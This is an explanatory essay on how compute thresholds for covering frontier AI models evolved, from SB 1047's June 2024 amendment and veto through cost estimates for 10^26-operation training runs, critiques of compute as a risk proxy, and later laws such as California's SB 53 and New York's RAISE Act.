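The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and on 5 June Wiener changed the definition again. FastDemocracy (2024), a legislative tracker, lists the changes as "author's amendments", so no committee had imposed them. In the California Legislature's amended text of 5 June, a covered model had to meet two conditions:

- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
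- that amount of computing power would cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, as the developer reasonably assessed them at the time of training

The $100 million threshold would rise with California's consumer price index from 2026. Because the bill used market prices, a company could not escape the definition by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

The amendment removed the similar-performance clause. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, confirmed the removal in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* (2024) and linked it to critics' worries that many models would soon pass 10^26 FLOP and that the clause would eventually cover smaller ones. Wiener said that the bill now focused on "well-resourced developers" and left startups "free to innovate without any new burdens". The amendment also wrote his February prediction about cost into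 the definition.

The amendment also reversed how the definition would change over time. The table compares three definitions after two years, using the same eight-month halving and assuming that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2026. The price drop is only illustrative, and the figures ignore inflation.

| Definition | Smallest covered training run in 2026 | Cost in 2026 | Compute needed for the same performance in 2024 |
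|---|---|---|---|
| With the similar-performance clause (March to May) | 1.25 × 10^25 | $6 million | 10^26 |
| 10^26 operations alone | 10^26 | $50 million | 8 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 operations and over $100 million (June) | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | 1.6 × 10^27 |

On these assumptions, a developer in 2026 could use sixteen times as much compute under the June definition as under the previous one before any duties applied.

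Mowshowitz objected to this. He wrote that the bill would previously have become stricter as algorithms improved, but would now become weaker as computing got cheaper. He expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million before the end of 2024, after which the dollar figure would decide which models were covered and the compute figure would hardly matter. He thought the practical damage might not be large, because the leading companies would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a training run. He also granted that nobody could now plausibly claim the bill would burden academics or small businesses.

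Other supporters of the bill had wanted the clause removed and preferred 10^26 on its own. They thought a single number would be easier to understand and would cause less alarm. They distrusted benchmarks, which developers can game, and did not want disputes about test scores to decide whom the law applied to. They also pointed out that the price of computing falls more slowly than algorithms improve, so a fixed number of operations would stay expensive for much longer than a fixed level of performance. They accepted that a 10^25 model might one day be dangerous but exempt. Some were not much troubled by the $100 million condition either, since they expected the first hazardous models to be very expensive.

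Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting the Frontier Model Division reset the compute threshold. The proposal kept the $100 million cost threshold, which only the legislature could change. The Division could have released many developers from the bill by raising the compute threshold to 10^27, but lowering it to 10^25 would have achieved almost nothing, because a run of that size cost far less than $100 million. The Division therefore could not have covered the dangerous 10^25 model that committee staff had worried about.

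## Whether only the largest developers were captured, 2024 to 2026

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in late August. It let the state's Government Operations Agency reset the compute threshold, much as the Assembly committee had proposed. Until the end of 2026, a covered model still needed more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would also become the developer of a covered model. From 1 January 2027, the agency would set the number of operations and update it every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed that date, 10^26 would remain in force until it issued a regulation. The legal blog Inside Global Tech pointed out that the agency could not change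 the dollar condition.

The agency had to aim the definition at models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. It had to consider federal thresholds, the views of academics, industry and open-source developers, and the compute used to train any covered models already identified as dangerous. The last criterion could not have given the agency a reason to lower the threshold, because covered models are by definition above it. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would not have counted. To lower the threshold, the agency would have needed reasons from other sources, such as the scientific literature.

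Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its threshold. He wrote in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also quoted his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The gap he described in the first complaint is real, and a lower threshold for biological models would have partly closed it. The second complaint is an argument for a different kind of law, since rules about high-risk settings would do little about a model that helps a stranger build a weapon.

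President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations by then, and neither the federal rule nor California's bill was in force when the first one did.

### The first models above the threshold

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that such a training run takes about 100 days, so xAI probably did most of the training while the executive order still required reports. SB 1047 would have taken effect too late for its pre-training duties to apply to Grok-3, but in time for its pre-release duties.

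In mid-2025, Epoch AI also compiled a list of models above 10^25 operations. These are some of the largest, with two leading models for which it had no estimate:

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative comparison with earlier models |
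| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data (still in training) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | None | Probably above 10^25 |
| o3 | OpenAI | None | Probably above 10^25 |

Only the Grok-3 figure is firmly above 10^26. Epoch thought Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that spans the threshold. Epoch also inferred compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5 anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. In mid-2025, therefore, one model was almost certainly above the threshold, one was probably above it, and outsiders could not tell whether several others were.

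The drafters' expectation had largely proved correct to that point. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covered much more. Epoch's full list had 33 models above that level from twelve developers, including the startups Inflection and Mistral (as Clark had guessed) and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

The best public figures for 2026 are projections. Epoch's median forecast was about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios for the later date ranging from 10 to 80. It expected over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a slower rise, to 81 by the end of 2028, a total Epoch's median reaches about a year earlier. Both forecasts count models rather than developers, so a company that releases three large models a year adds three to the total. Epoch also leaves out models that are not "notable" and counts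 all versions built on one large training run as a single model.

Nobody outside the companies can check these projections properly, because developers now publish so little. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok-3, it would have reached about 8 × 10^27 by December 2026, about 80 times the threshold. Yet an Epoch overview that includes survey data from July 2026 lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. Growth may have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 reinforced doubts about ever larger training runs. It is also quite possible that companies have trained much larger models without saying so.

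The number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 is probably between ten and several dozen, and the number of developers is smaller. OpenAI and Google are very likely among those developers, given the hardware they own.

### What a 10^26 run costs now

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024, Paul Scharre forecast when a developer would first train a model with 10^26 FLOP. He started from GPT-4 and assumed that the compute behind the largest models would double every seven months. On that trend, a developer would reach 10^26 FLOP in early 2024, at a cost of about $155 million in 2022 dollars. That was about a year too early, although he had warned that the date would depend on the plans of a few companies. The first known run above the threshold, by xAI, used nearly five times 10^26 FLOP, so it was much larger than the run whose cost he had estimated.

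Scharre expected the cost to fall as chips improved. The computing power that a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years, which gives

cost after *t* years = $155 million ÷ 2^(*t* ÷ 2.1)

This comes to about $60 million at the end of 2026 and $30 million in 2029. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, started from a lower price of $70 million for a 10^26 run. They assumed that an H100 chip rented for $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic. With the same rate of decline, their figure would now be about $30 million. Both results are extrapolations, and actual rental prices also depend on how many companies are competing for chips.

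On either figure, Wiener's $100 million claim is out of date. A run costing $30 million to $60 million is still far beyond a university laboratory, but a well-funded startup could pay for one. The 10^26 FLOP threshold alone therefore no longer captures only the richest developers. It still excludes nearly everyone else, and Scharre thought that would remain true through the 2020s.

SB 1047's second condition, a training cost above $100 million, would have excluded cheaper runs. At these prices, a developer would now need roughly 1.7 to 3.3 × 10^26 operations to spend that much, so the 10^26 threshold would have no effect of its own. Mowshowitz had predicted this for the end of 2024. At Heim and Koessler's price, it was already true when the legislature voted, and at Scharre's, it became true around the middle of 2025. Grok-3 would have met both conditions easily. If Epoch's estimate is right,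 Claude Opus 4's training run would have cost between $85 million and $170 million at early-2025 prices, so whether the bill covered it could have depended on which market prices Anthropic used.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

A threshold that selects the right companies can still be a poor guide to danger. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for any fixed number to work. No policy had included a reason for using 10^26 or 10^25 rather than another figure. The harms that researchers had already linked to scale, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, appeared in models far below either threshold.

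Scharre agreed that the threshold "was not chosen to reflect known hazards". But he saw the lack of knowledge about larger models as a reason to require reports, which would show regulators what those models could do.

Hooker's main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. These comparisons weaken the case for a compute threshold less than they seem to, because developers often train small models on much more text, which raises the compute used. The winner in both pairs was also newer, so the results are good evidence that methods and data improve over time. They don't show that a developer could cut its compute today without losing performance, and Heim and Koessler argued that with a given method it generally could not.

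Heim and Koessler conceded that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", because it only loosely predicts a model's capabilities, which only loosely predict its risk. They still thought it was good enough for an initial filter, after which tests of the model itself would determine which safeguards it needs. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, even though platforms don't suddenly become harmful at that size.

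Treating the threshold as a filter seems enough to answer the complaint that 10^26 marks no real boundary. It answers Newsom's complaint less well, because a filter misses dangerous models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler left some of those models to other laws.

Their defence also fits the executive order better than it fits SB 1047. They accepted precautions triggered by compute alone, provided developers could drop the precautions if tests showed they were unnecessary. The final bill adjusted some duties to the level of risk but no longer contained the limited duty exemption, so a developer whose 10^26 model had passed every test would have remained covered unless the agency raised the threshold.

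Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Using a percentile would limit the number of covered models. But the threshold would rise as leading models used more compute, so a model dangerous enough to be covered one year could fall below the threshold a few years later without having become any safer. For this reason, Scharre saw a case for keeping the threshold at 10^26. He projected that leading models would use 10^28 operations by the late 2020s, and calculated that better algorithms would take about five more years to reduce the compute needed for the same performance to 10^26. A fixed threshold would then cover the later models that matched that performance with less compute.

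### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. They wrote that later training usually added about 1 per cent, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They expected any shift away from pre-training to be gradual.

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month of the veto. It was the first of the "reasoning" models, which developers train heavily by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Such a model also works through many intermediate steps before it answers, so each use takes far more computation. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and the 1 per cent assumption is no longer reliable. Suppose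 a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but a regulator who followed Heim and Koessler's advice would record only 7 × 10^25 and treat the model as below the threshold.

That problem can be solved simply by counting all the training. Inference, the computation done when a model is used, is harder to deal with. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that users could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by letting it compute for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people used the model, which a developer can't know before training it.

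Hooker had raised inference as a weakness in July 2024, before o1 existed, and events have strengthened her case. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that performance levels off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computation, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. Inference also costs money with every use, which favours rich users much as expensive training favours rich developers.

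The filter argument now holds only in part. The largest training runs still deserve a close look, but a regulator has less reason to assume that models just below the threshold are harmless. Models also need plenty of computation during follow-up tests, or the results will understate what they can do. Heim and Koessler had already recommended testing models with the enhancements that users would have.

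*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* went further in February 2025, calling for more transparency and for oversight of new technical bottlenecks as development changed. Lawmakers have mostly kept the old measure. *Beyond Training* surveyed the existing threshold rules in September 2026 and found none that attached a duty to inference.

### What later rules kept

Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with no minimum training cost. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so the company in the example above would be covered.

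A revenue test instead keeps the heavier duties on big companies, however cheap a 10^26 run becomes. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would therefore avoid those duties even if it trained the largest model in the world.

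SB 53 also dropped the power to reset the threshold, so only the legislature can change it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. Because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report, and no longer regulates whether they may train or release a model, an outdated threshold would do less damage than under SB 1047.

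New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two conditions as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost condition with California's $500 million revenue test.

The federal government dropped the compute threshold. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets no amount of compute for a "covered frontier model". Agencies must develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what level of capability makes a model "covered". Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted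 partners.

This measures a danger directly, as critics of compute thresholds had wanted, but it covers only one kind. It needs no public number because participation is voluntary and the order rules out mandatory licences. California and New York can fine developers who break their rules, so those developers need a threshold they can check for themselves.
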